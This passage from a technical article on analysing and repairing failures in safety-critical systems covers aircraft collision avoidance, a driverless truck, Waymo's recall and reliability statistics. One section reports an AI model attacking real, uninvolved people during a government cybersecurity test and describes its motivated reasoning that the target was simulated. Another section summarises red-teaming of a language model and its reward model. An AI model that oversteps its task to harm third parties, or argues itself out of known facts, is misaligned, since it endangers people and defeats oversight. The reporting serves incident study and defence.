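| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 165 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 115 |

A much simpler driving model, often used in academic tests, collided in 40.1% of Monte Carlo runs, so the scene was not easy. The commercial software had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by the rule of three suggests a collision rate below 0.15% in this scene under these errors.

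Adaptive stress testing found collisions for about two cents of computing each, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion method. Its trained adversary also caused a collision in every run when the researchers moved the cut-in five metres closer or farther away. However, its collisions resembled one another, a problem known as *mode collapse*. The diffusion method found more varied collisions, caused by much more likely errors, even though adaptive stress testing is designed to look for likely failures. This comparison of likelihoods is rough, because it uses log-densities from runs that may differ in length.

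Part of the explanation may be the adversary's reward, which subtracts a penalty from every run that ends safely. When the researchers were choosing settings, a penalty of 1,000 led to collisions in 72% of runs, with an average log-density of −2,124. A penalty of 10,000 raised the share to 96% but lowered the log-density to −5,360. Across all the settings they tried, the share ranged from 3% to 100%. The 94.6% therefore applies to one adversary after one training run, and we can infer very little about the truck from it.

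#### Finding a common shape

To see what the adversary's collisions had in common, the researchers used *principal component analysis* (PCA). Each run becomes a list of errors, one for each moment. PCA finds the pattern over time along which these lists differ most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. A few patterns can then approximate each run:

$$\text{errors in run } i \;\approx\; \mu + c_{i1}v_1 + c_{i2}v_2 + \dots + c_{ik}v_k$$

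where $\mu$ is the average list, the $v$'s are the patterns, and the $c$'s are how much of each pattern run $i$ contains. If the errors at three moments were (1, 2, 4) in one run, (2, 4, 8) in the next and (3, 6, 12) in a third, the single pattern (1, 2, 4) would account for all the variation.

The researchers applied this to 300 collisions from the trained adversary. They used a standard clustering method to sort the patterns into three groups, then converted the groups back into sequences of errors, which they named "eigenfailures". The truck collided in every scene where they tested these sequences, so the patterns contain enough information to reproduce a failure. The patterns also tended to be largest just before the collision, which suggests that the truck is most sensitive to errors then.

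The sideways errors followed nearly the same pattern in every collision. The errors along the road varied more, and their first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation. The researchers concluded that errors along the road have more influence on the outcome. This does not follow, because PCA measures how much the failures differ from one another. A condition that every collision needs will hardly vary among them, so PCA may give it little weight. The researchers themselves say that a collision in this scene requires a leftward error, which is a sideways error.

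The eigenfailures also contained a rightward error shortly before impact, which the researchers consider unnecessary and attribute to the adversary's attempts to increase its reward. An engineer who assumed the whole pattern caused the collisions might look for a fault that makes sensors drift right. Rerunning the collisions without the rightward error would show whether it contributed and which direction of error matters more.

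#### Unavoidable collisions and planner failures

Nine of the diffusion method's 300 runs ended in a collision, and in ten others the truck came within 1.5 seconds of one. The researchers sorted the nine collisions by how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid them. They classed four as unavoidable because the required deceleration exceeded 7 metres per second squared, the most the truck could manage, and the other five as failures of the planner, the software that chooses the truck's path and speed.

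The required deceleration depends on when one measures it. For a truck closing on a vehicle at speed $v$ with a gap $g$, it is

$$\frac{v^2}{2g}$$

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the truck needs to brake at 5 metres per second squared when the gap is 10 metres and at 10 when the gap is 5 metres, so half a second of delay makes an avoidable collision unavoidable. In the truck study, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before impact, but the required deceleration passed the limit an average of only 0.23 seconds before impact. An earlier response might have helped if the other vehicle was already in the truck's path, but braking could not have helped if that vehicle entered the path only in the last quarter of a second.

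"Planner failure" is also only part of the explanation for the other five collisions. The truck was acting on a false position in all nine, and random errors from the same distribution never caused a collision in 2,000 runs, so an unusual sequence of perception errors very probably contributed every time. The label is useful to the planner's developers because it identifies the collisions in which the truck could still have stopped, but someone working on the sensors could reasonably attribute the same five to perception errors.

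### Replaying an AI agent's decision

Causes are harder to isolate in an AI agent because its behaviour depends on everything it has read and written so far. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

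In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had described its target as simulated. The obvious explanation was that it had mistaken a real target for a simulated one, in which case better information should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation at AISI by replaying part of the run. Long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the system periodically replaces the history with a summary. The investigators made such a summary of the history up to just before a key step in the attack, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses of the model's tools, so none of the model's actions reached the real internet.

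The researchers first replaced wording that had misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, each indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test or that the internet was real. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the test's scope.

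Adding about four clarifications was enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, however, it still continued the attack in every one of 25 runs, which supports a true rate of at least 89% at 95% confidence. When the investigators also added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

So the absence of an explicit prohibition contributed to the attacks, while the missing information did not, at least from this point in the run. Järviniemi and colleagues stress how worrying the three remaining attacks are, but the drop from 25 to three is also the largest effect they report for any edit, and far too large for chance to explain. The clarifications might have had a different effect from an earlier starting point, because the summary described an attack that was already under way. If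 the model had learned that the target was real before making any plan, it might not have made one.

In some replays, Mythos 5 still described the target as simulated despite the investigators' clarifying edits to the evidence. When they questioned it after every turn, it gave this answer more often as the task went on. They interpreted this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the target was real. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers have these files too. Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a general lack of ability does not explain them.

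All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as further evidence of motivated reasoning, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the target was real and invalid arguments are more common for false conclusions. A fairer test would repeat the experiment with a simulated target and an incentive to believe it was real.

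#### Other models, and where Anthropic differs

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the investigators just asked whether the target was real.

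The investigators then built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether similar attacks occurred elsewhere. Mythos 5 tried to carry out an attack in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. When they held back, some models mostly wrote in their reasoning that the attack was harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 and two others mostly cited practical obstacles. If these stated reasons are what stopped them, removing the obstacles would lead to more attacks by Mythos 5 and those two models, but not by the models that cited harm or the limits of the task.

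Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic also analysed the AISI incident and judged the behaviour severe. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on whether newer Anthropic models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. AISI's investigators say they cannot confidently credit better alignment, because the newer models recognised the tests as alignment tests far more often. Anthropic apparently gives more weight to training.

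Comparing models cannot settle this, since the newer ones differ from Mythos 5 in both respects. A replay could help by keeping the model the same and removing the clues that reveal a test. If a newer model began attacking once the clues were gone, awareness of being tested would be a contributing factor. Removing the clues is difficult because nobody has a complete list of them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four separate incidents in which Claude was told during a test that it had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected it. Järviniemi and colleagues write that Anthropic's analysis had also found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards treating real targets as simulated. The false statement about internet access could have contributed to those four incidents, but it cannot explain the one at AISI, where the testers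 had connected the model to the internet on purpose.

### Where to stop asking

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised the search for a "root cause". An investigator works backwards from an accident, and every event has earlier events behind it. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson argues that the stopping point is largely arbitrary. Investigators stop when they reach an event that looks familiar or that they know how to fix, or when they run out of information. They often stop at an operator's mistake, because it is hard to trace causes back through a person's decision.

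Any one of four changes would have prevented the NMAC between aircraft A and B described above, and a pilots' trainer, a software engineer and an airspace planner could each name a different root cause. AISI looked for causes in the model, but another investigator could have attributed the failure to the test's open internet connection or to the safeguards that the testers had switched off. AISI (2026) acknowledges this, saying that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

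In a simulation, a failure can be traced back only as far as the causes the simulator models. Lee and colleagues fixed the pilot's delay at five seconds, so their reruns can show that the delay matters but not why a pilot might take that long. The turns that brought the aircraft together came from a statistical model that doesn't include the controllers, weather or airline schedules that might have led to them.

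Claims about causes can still be tested objectively, despite Leveson's criticism. Everyone who runs the simulator with the pilot responding after one second will get the same answer about whether the NMAC still happens. AISI's replays likewise ruled out an explanation that many people would have found natural. Investigators still have to choose which contributing factor to emphasise, and they can make that choice openly by stating who could change each factor.

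She also objects that chains of events are the wrong model for many accidents. In complex systems, every part may work as designed while their interaction is unsafe. The three aircraft with conflicting messages fit this description closely. No event in that chain is a fault, and the best explanation is that the design has aircraft coordinate in pairs. Replays can find such a cause only if someone thinks to replace the coordination rule as well as individual messages.

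### Shares are not frequencies

The number of failures in each group doesn't show how common that kind of failure would be in service, because a search does not draw failures at random. If 12 of 18 NMACs involved a badly timed crossing, the proportion in service could still differ from two-thirds. Lee and colleagues' main search returned only the highest-scoring path from each starting position, so a position from which a thousand different failures were possible contributed one NMAC, just like a position with only one.

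Mode collapse can distort the shares even more. A search for the most likely failure path may return the same mode every time, even if most of the failure probability is in other modes, spread across many paths that are each less likely.

If the engineer knows how likely the method was to produce each failure, importance weights can correct the shares. With $w_i$ for the weight of failure $i$, the estimated share of mode $m$ is

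$$\hat{s}_m = \frac{\sum_{i \in m} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the imaginary simulator with five trajectories, the equal proposal would draw failures C, D and E about ten times each in 30 runs. Counting the draws would give each failure a share of about a third. Weighting the draws by 0.015, 0.012 and 0.003 respectively gives shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, which match the failure distribution.

This correction is seldom available for adaptive stress testing, because the adversary changes as it learns and nobody calculates the overall chance that it would have produced a given path. Weighting also cannot account for failure modes that the search never found.

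The truck study's diffusion method is better suited to estimating each cause's share of failures, since it aims to sample from the failure distribution. Even if it succeeded, nine collisions are too few to estimate those shares well. Five planner failures out of nine are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true share anywhere from 21% to 86%. The estimates would also apply only to one kind of manoeuvre under an assumed distribution of errors.

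The same caution applies to the AISI percentages. The replays began from a run the investigators chose because it contained an attack, so 25 out of 25 is the rate only for that situation. In the 100 scenarios, every run began with a history of failed attempts at the task, which is probably when an agent is most inclined to try something it should not. The 60% rate is evidence that the behaviour was not limited to one transcript, but ordinary users of Mythos 5 would have encountered it far less often.

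## Repairing a system and testing the repair

Engineers who know what contributed to a failure must still choose a repair, because several changes may each prevent it. A repair also changes what happens in encounters that were already safe, which far outnumber the failures.

### Weighing a rare harm against a frequent cost

Warning earlier could prevent some of the NMACs caused by sudden dives, but Lee and colleagues point out that it would also produce more unnecessary advisories.

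A small expected-cost calculation makes the choice explicit. Let $c_N$ be the cost of an NMAC and $c_A$ the cost of an unnecessary advisory. A repair that prevents $\Delta N$ NMACs and adds $\Delta A$ unnecessary advisories is worthwhile if

$$\Delta N\, c_N > \Delta A\, c_A$$

All figures in the table are invented and apply to a million encounters. The last column counts one NMAC as 10,000 unnecessary advisories.

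| Design | NMACs | Unnecessary advisories | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current design | 200 | 50,000 | 2,050,000 |
| Warn earlier whenever level aircraft will pass close together | 198 | 80,000 | 2,060,000 |
| Allow for aircraft crossing in altitude during the pilot's delay | 180 | 55,000 | 1,855,000 |

Earlier warnings prevent two NMACs but add enough unnecessary advisories to slightly outweigh that benefit. They would be worthwhile only to someone who considered an NMAC at least 15,000 times as bad as an unnecessary advisory. The threshold for the repair to crossings is only 250 times, so people who disagree widely about how bad each outcome is could still agree to make it.

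The answer also depends on how often each kind of failure happens, which a search for failures does not measure. If sudden dives caused twice as many NMACs as the designers thought, and earlier warnings prevented four instead of two, the break-even figure would fall from 15,000 to 7,500. Unnecessary advisories can also reduce safety. If crews came to distrust advisories and responded more slowly, and this caused three extra NMACs per million encounters, the earlier warnings would cause more NMACs than the two they were expected to prevent.

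A better design can sometimes reduce both the number of alerts and the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). In simulations that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS X issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS on one set of encounters, and its probability of an NMAC was 17% to 54% lower on three others. Once designers have settled on a design, they again have to trade one against the other in deciding when it should alert.

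### Searching for what a change made worse

A new version can fail less often overall and still fail in encounters that the old version handled safely. Engineers could look for these encounters by running random ones on both versions, but they would rarely find one in which the new version fails and the old one does not. Searching for failures of the new version and replaying each one on the old is more efficient, but the old version's behaviour does not guide the search.

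Lee and colleagues' *differential adaptive stress testing* runs two simulators side by side. They are identical except that one contains the system under test and the other a baseline, such as the previous version. Each second, the adversary picks one random seed and gives it to both. The reward favours runs in which the system under test fails, the baseline stays safe, and the disturbances in both simulators are likely:

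$$G = g_1 - g_2 + \sum_t \left[\log p_t^{(1)} + \log p_t^{(2)}\right]$$

$$g_i = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run in simulator } i \text{ ends in failure} \\ -d_i & \text{if it ends safely} \end{cases}$$

Simulator 1 contains the system under test, and simulator 2 contains the baseline. $R_E$ is the bonus for a failure, $d_i$ is the miss distance, and $p_t^{(i)}$ is the likelihood of the disturbance at step $t$. The adversary is the same tree search as before, because two simulators that share a seed function as one larger simulator.

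The size of the bonus matters here too. With no bonus, and leaving likelihood aside, a path on which the system under test has an NMAC and the baseline keeps the aircraft 500 feet apart scores 500. A path on which neither system fails scores 1,700 if the miss distance is 300 feet with the system under test and 2,000 feet with the baseline. The first path scores higher only if the bonus exceeds 1,200.

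As in the reruns described earlier, shared seeds stop producing identical disturbances once the two systems behave differently. The adversary searches for seeds that are unlucky for one system and lucky for the other, so it could find them even if the systems differed only in one harmless advisory. Only repeated runs with new seeds would show whether the difference mattered.

#### ACAS X against TCAS

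Lee and colleagues compared a later ACAS X prototype with TCAS II version 7.1 in both directions. In each direction, they searched from 2,700 starting encounters, with 3,000 runs per encounter, and kept the ten highest-scoring paths.

| System under test | Baseline | Paths returned | NMACs in the system under test only | Starting encounters that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
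| TCAS | ACAS X | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

Dividing 28 by 27,000 does not give a failure rate. The search selected the 27,000 paths by score from 8.1 million runs, and those runs were not random either, because the adversary had steered them. Ten paths from one starting encounter may also be nearly identical. The counts leave out every encounter in which both systems would fail, so they could not give either system's total failure rate even if the paths were random.

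Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the search found 39% more NMACs for TCAS than for ACAS X, since random simulations also favour ACAS X. The number of starting encounters is probably a better measure, because it does not count near copies separately. By that measure TCAS did worse by a factor of 2.2 (22 encounters to 10). The evidence is still modest because these numbers are small. If both systems were equally prone to such failures, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty.

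The individual encounters are more useful to a designer than the totals. In one, two aircraft were closing vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could do so. It then strengthened its advisories in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely.

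In one encounter where TCAS failed but ACAS X did not, the aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed them. Because the pilots took time to respond, the aircraft crossed twice more and had a near mid-air collision (NMAC) on the third crossing. ACAS X resolved the encounter by instructing the aircraft to cross slightly earlier and keeping to that instruction.

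Both encounters involve badly timed crossings, which were already a known ACAS X failure mode. The new system therefore did not eliminate it, although in simulations it roughly halved the number of encounters in which aircraft crossed in altitude.

Two versions of a system can also differ in important ways even when neither has an accident. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) compares how far the original and updated versions of a system depart from an expected relationship. For example, a driverless car approaching a pedestrian should slow down when visibility gets worse. The method searches for scenes in which one version violates this expectation more than the other, so it can show that an update improved behaviour in some conditions and worsened it in others.

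### How much of the old record still counts

A repaired system differs from the one engineers tested. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a record of past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict. A small change can drastically reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the record from before the repair remains relevant. It is hard to decide how much weight to give that record.

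In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) examined how long engineers should test a nuclear reactor's protection system after it has failed a test and been repaired. The owner wanted to show with 99% confidence that the system would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If all failure probabilities are assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the first test requires 4,602 demands without a failure.

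One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and require another 4,602 demands without a failure. This ignores the earlier failure, although it seems cautious because it also gives no credit for the demands that the old version handled correctly. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand has a 1% chance of passing each test, so it would eventually pass if its owner kept repeating the test, even if the repairs achieved nothing.

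Littlewood and Wright instead keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair made no difference. After $j$ failures in $n$ demands, the probability density of the failure probability $p$ is proportional to

$$p^{\,j}(1-p)^{\,n-j}$$

Testing continues until this distribution gives a 99% probability that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000. With one failure, that takes 6,635 demands in total. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system has to handle another 5,635 without failing, about 1,000 more than the original test required.

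This rule can still be lenient. If the first failure came on demand 4,602, the second test would need only 2,033 clean demands. Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule based on the chance that the system will get through a stated period of future use. For a system in continuous operation, with all failure rates equally likely beforehand, the chance of surviving another $t_0$ hours after $j$ failures in $t$ hours is

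$$\left(\frac{t}{t+t_0}\right)^{j+1}$$

When there are no failures, this is the formula Littlewood and Strigini used. Each failure multiplies the chance of survival by the same fraction, and compensating for it takes roughly as much additional testing as the first test. The table compares the two rules for the reactor. The stricter rule requires about a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, a target chosen so that both rules initially require 4,602 demands without a failure.

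| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands under the first rule | Further clean demands under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the stricter rule, the second test is always longer than the first. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) use an extended form of conservative Bayesian inference to make this kind of prediction.

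Neither stopping rule gives credit for the repair, unlike the reliability growth models that Butler and Finelli criticised. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that a fault may have contributed almost nothing to the failure rate, so removing it may barely lower that rate. But the rules can still be too optimistic, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model does not allow for this. The rules also assume that tests resemble real demands, so a failure that an adversary found on its 1,000th run cannot be counted as a failure on the 1,000th demand.

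#### Evidence that the new version is better

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that engineers can get too favourable an estimate if they start from what they believed about the old version and update it with tests of the new one. Engineers often have good reason to think that a repair helped, but the estimate can be too favourable even if the new version is certainly no worse.

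Suppose the old system was equally likely to fail on one demand in 100 or one in 10,000. If the repair changed nothing, 1,000 demands without a failure would practically rule out the first possibility, leaving a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose instead that, if the old system failed once in 100 demands, the repair improved it to one failure in 1,000. A system that fails this rarely has a 37% chance of passing the test, so a pass no longer rules out the worse possibility, and the chance of failure on the next demand is 3.6 in 10,000. This is higher than if the repair had changed nothing, even though the repair did not make the system worse, because the remaining faults are harder to detect.

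Salako and colleagues allow for some doubt about whether the new version is better. In one example, an assessor is 90% sure in advance that each version meets its design goal, and 95% sure that the new one is at least as reliable as the old. As the old version completes more runs without failure, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the new one rises until about 460 million runs, then falls. This fall occurs because the assumptions leave a 5% chance that the repair made the system less reliable, and in the worst case the old version was almost perfect. A longer record without failures is stronger evidence that the old version was almost perfect, which makes this worst case more probable.

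It would be strange to distrust a repaired system because its predecessor never failed. The result suggests that "95% sure it is no worse" leaves out most engineers' belief that a small repair to an almost perfect system seldom ruins it. An assessor who wants to use the old record has to state that belief and find evidence for it, such as how often similar repairs have reduced reliability.

### Repairs that remove only the known examples

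A repair can prevent every recorded failure without removing the cause. In the simplified encounter between aircraft A and B, a rule that reversed the advisory only when A was exactly 60 feet above B would prevent that NMAC, but not one in which A started 65 feet above B. This is *overfitting*, the machine learning term for when a model learns its training examples rather than the pattern behind them.

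Replaying the seeds of a known failure is an especially weak test of a repair. Once the repaired system issues a different advisory, the manoeuvres change, and most sequences of manoeuvres end safely, so the old failure would probably disappear even if the change did not make the system safer.

Testing variants of a failure is more informative than rerunning only the original. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a tool that takes a failure of driving software, extracts the pattern that caused it, and generates other scenes with the same pattern. It also checks whether each new failure arose in the same way, since a variant might fail for an unrelated reason. After an update, engineers rerun the full set of scenes to see whether the cause has gone, weakened or persisted.

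A new attack on the repaired system is an even harder test to pass. *P2Patch* (2026) describes an AI agent that attacked patches for software security flaws after each patch had passed its original checks. The agent got past 41% of the patches by exploiting the same flaw in another way. In four cases, it was still finding new ways when it reached its limit of four rounds.

A repair can be useful even if a second attack succeeds. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports a similar test on rubrics, the lists of marking criteria that a language model uses to score answers. After the first repair, an adversary found a new way to cheat in 247 of 293 cases. But as the repairs continued, the average lead of a cheating answer over an honest one fell from 0.43 to 0.01.

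#### A fresh search after retraining

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of repair on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Developers often train such models with a *reward model*, a second model that scores the first one's answers. If the reward model scores a harmful answer highly, training can reinforce the harmful behaviour, so Liang and colleagues searched for weaknesses in both models.

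Liang and colleagues' attacking model built each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, such as a forensics expert who wants a realistic fake for a courtroom demonstration. It reused successful combinations more often. Of 4,000 samples, 63.5% exposed a weakness in the language model, the reward model or both. The researchers first retrained the reward model on these failures, then used it to retrain the language model. They also included ordinary requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that the language model would not learn to refuse too much.

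They then searched the repaired system again from scratch. They also tested it on HarmBench and StrongReject, two published collections of harmful requests, and on XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Search for weaknesses: share of attempts that succeeded | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| HarmBench: answers not rated completely safe | 25% | 5% |
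| StrongReject: answers not rated completely safe | 21% | 3% |
| XSTest: harmless requests refused | 7% | 10% |

The second search would have succeeded far more often if the models had only memorised their training prompts. The repair also worked on requests from other sources, but less well. Failures fell about fivefold on HarmBench and sevenfold on StrongReject, compared with fifteenfold in the search. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the search also counted prompts that caused only the reward model to err. Still, one would expect this gap if part of the repair were specific to how the attacking model builds its prompts.

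Liang and colleagues say the remaining failures often involved complex reasoning or requests where it is debatable whether an answer would be harmful. They argue that eliminating these failures would make the model refuse too many harmless requests. When they left out the training data meant to prevent over-refusal, unsafe answers on StrongReject fell from 3% to 1%, but wrongly refused requests on XSTest rose from 10% to 19%. This resembles the trade-off between NMACs and unnecessary advisories. But they did not retrain the model on the remaining failures, so some might have been repairable without many more wrong refusals.

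The fresh search could also find only the kinds of attack it was built to produce, which were single prompts in ordinary language. Liang and colleagues note that it may miss failures in long conversations, and that they did not design the method to defend against attacks that append a specially computed string of characters to a request. The 4.3% success rate therefore applies to one kind of attacker, and another kind might succeed much more often.

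#### A repair in service

Regulators are examining whether a software repair to Waymo's cars worked. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo said it had finished updating the software by mid-November 2025. In December it announced a formal recall and said it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

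The violations continued, and the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is examining incidents in Austin, Texas, including two in January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the recorded incidents had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined whether the update removed one cause and left others, or failed to remove the original cause in some circumstances.

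Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). How strongly this suggests that the repair worked depends on how many stopped school buses the cars have met since then, and schools were closed for part of that time. Citations also include only violations that somebody noticed and reported, so the cars may have committed violations that were never cited.

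## From a simulated probability to risk in operation

The number of failures in service depends partly on how often the dangerous situation arises, as with Waymo's school-bus citations. A simulation usually covers only what happens once the situation has arisen. To predict harm, an engineer needs to know how often the situation arises, how often the system then fails, and how often a failure does damage.

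### From encounters to collisions

For aircraft, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, calculate the rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) as

$$\lambda_{\text{NMAC}} = \lambda_{\text{enc}} \times P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter})$$

where $\lambda_{\text{enc}}$ is the number of encounters per flight hour. An encounter begins when two aircraft have lost their standard separation and are on course to pass dangerously close. Multiplying the result by the chance that an NMAC is also a collision gives collisions per flight hour.

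Simulation supplies only $P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter})$. Lee and colleagues cite results for three sets of encounters:

| Set of encounters | TCAS version 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, drawn from the radar-based model described below | 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SAVAL | 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SA01, which shares its name with the reversal flaw in TCAS version 7.0 | 4.106 × 10⁻² | 1.873 × 10⁻² |

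None of these figures is a rate per flight hour, because most flight hours contain no encounter. Each figure also depends on the mix of encounters as well as the system. With the same software, the probability for ACAS Xa is more than 100 times higher on the third set than on the first.

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, give an encounter rate of 0.0163 per flight hour in the United States, or one every 61 hours. The European rate was 0.0023, or one every 431 hours. Without TCAS, an encounter had almost the same chance of ending in an NMAC in both places (0.0030 and 0.0028), so the hourly risk was about seven times higher in the United States. Combining these rates with the first row of the table gives:

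| System | Flight hours per NMAC at the US encounter rate | At the European encounter rate |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS version 7.1 | 280,000 | 2.0 million |
| ACAS Xa | 350,000 | 2.5 million |

The European column is only an illustration, because the simulated encounters were American. In Europe, aircraft in encounters are more often climbing or descending, which makes them harder for TCAS to track.

Even the American rate depends on which aircraft's flight hours one counts. Kochenderfer and colleagues used radar data from the same nine months and calculated one encounter every 48 hours. They counted only the flight hours of aircraft with an individual transponder code from air traffic control, whereas the figure of 61 hours matches a calculation using all recorded flight hours.

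Geometry gives a rough estimate of the chance that an NMAC is also a collision. In a simple model, each airliner is a box 120 feet wide and 40 feet tall, and two of them pass at a random offset within the NMAC limits. The boxes touch if the offset is less than 120 feet sideways and 40 feet vertically, which happens about 10% of the time.

Espindle and colleagues' data contained 393,077 encounters in nine months. If every aircraft had carried ACAS Xa, the first row of the table would imply about 69 NMACs and seven collisions in that time. American airliners do not collide that often, so the calculation must overstate their risk. One likely reason is that pilots who can see each other do not pass at random offsets. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that many of the recorded encounters may have been safe because a pilot had the other aircraft in sight.

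### How radar data become simulated encounters

The encounter model determines which situations the simulated system meets, and how often. A companion article by Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) traces such models back to 1984, when the first one used data from 12 radar sites and described only vertical motion. The 2008 model used more than 120 radars. Its developers built it in four steps:

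1. A filter picked out pairs of aircraft that had come close enough for TCAS to react. It removed formation flights, landings on parallel runways and other deliberate approaches.
2. Software described each encounter with 16 variables, including altitude, airspeed, turn rate, climb rate and the distances at the closest point.
3. A *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probability tables, recorded how these variables occur together. Sampling climb rate and turn rate separately, for instance, would produce aircraft that turn and climb at unrealistic speeds.
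4. A second network recorded how climb and turn rates change from one second to the next.

To generate an encounter, a computer randomly samples the situation at the aircraft's closest approach and the motion of each aircraft, then works out where both must have been about 40 seconds earlier. In most encounters sampled this way, the aircraft pass far apart. Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore suggest importance sampling, using a proposal distribution in which about 17% of encounters would be near mid-air collisions (NMACs) if neither aircraft took avoiding action.

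The filter also discarded every encounter below 1,000 feet above the ground, where TCAS does not issue resolution advisories. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says the jet's TCAS worked as designed but issued no resolution advisory because of its altitude limits. No number of simulations based on the 2008 model could have included a collision like this one. The NTSB has since pressed for lower altitude limits in ACAS Xa.

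### Small errors in the noise, large errors in the tail

Suppose a system fails when a sensor error exceeds a fixed limit, and the engineer assumes that these errors follow a normal distribution. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the estimates are too low by the following factors:

| Limit, in assumed standard deviations | Estimated failure probability | True failure probability | True value divided by estimate |
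|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 77 |

For a limit of $k$ assumed standard deviations, and a true standard deviation $r$ times the assumed one, the last column is roughly

$$r\,\exp\!\left[\frac{k^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{r^2}\right)\right]$$

The square of $k$ in the exponent means that the same small mistake matters far more for rarer failures.

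More runs do not reduce this error. With a limit of five standard deviations, an estimate from ten billion runs would have a sampling error of about 2% but would still be nearly ten times too low.

Taking more measurements of the noise reduces the error in its estimated standard deviation, typically from about 10% with fifty measurements to about 1% with five thousand. An error of 1% changes the probability of a five-standard-deviation event by less than a third.

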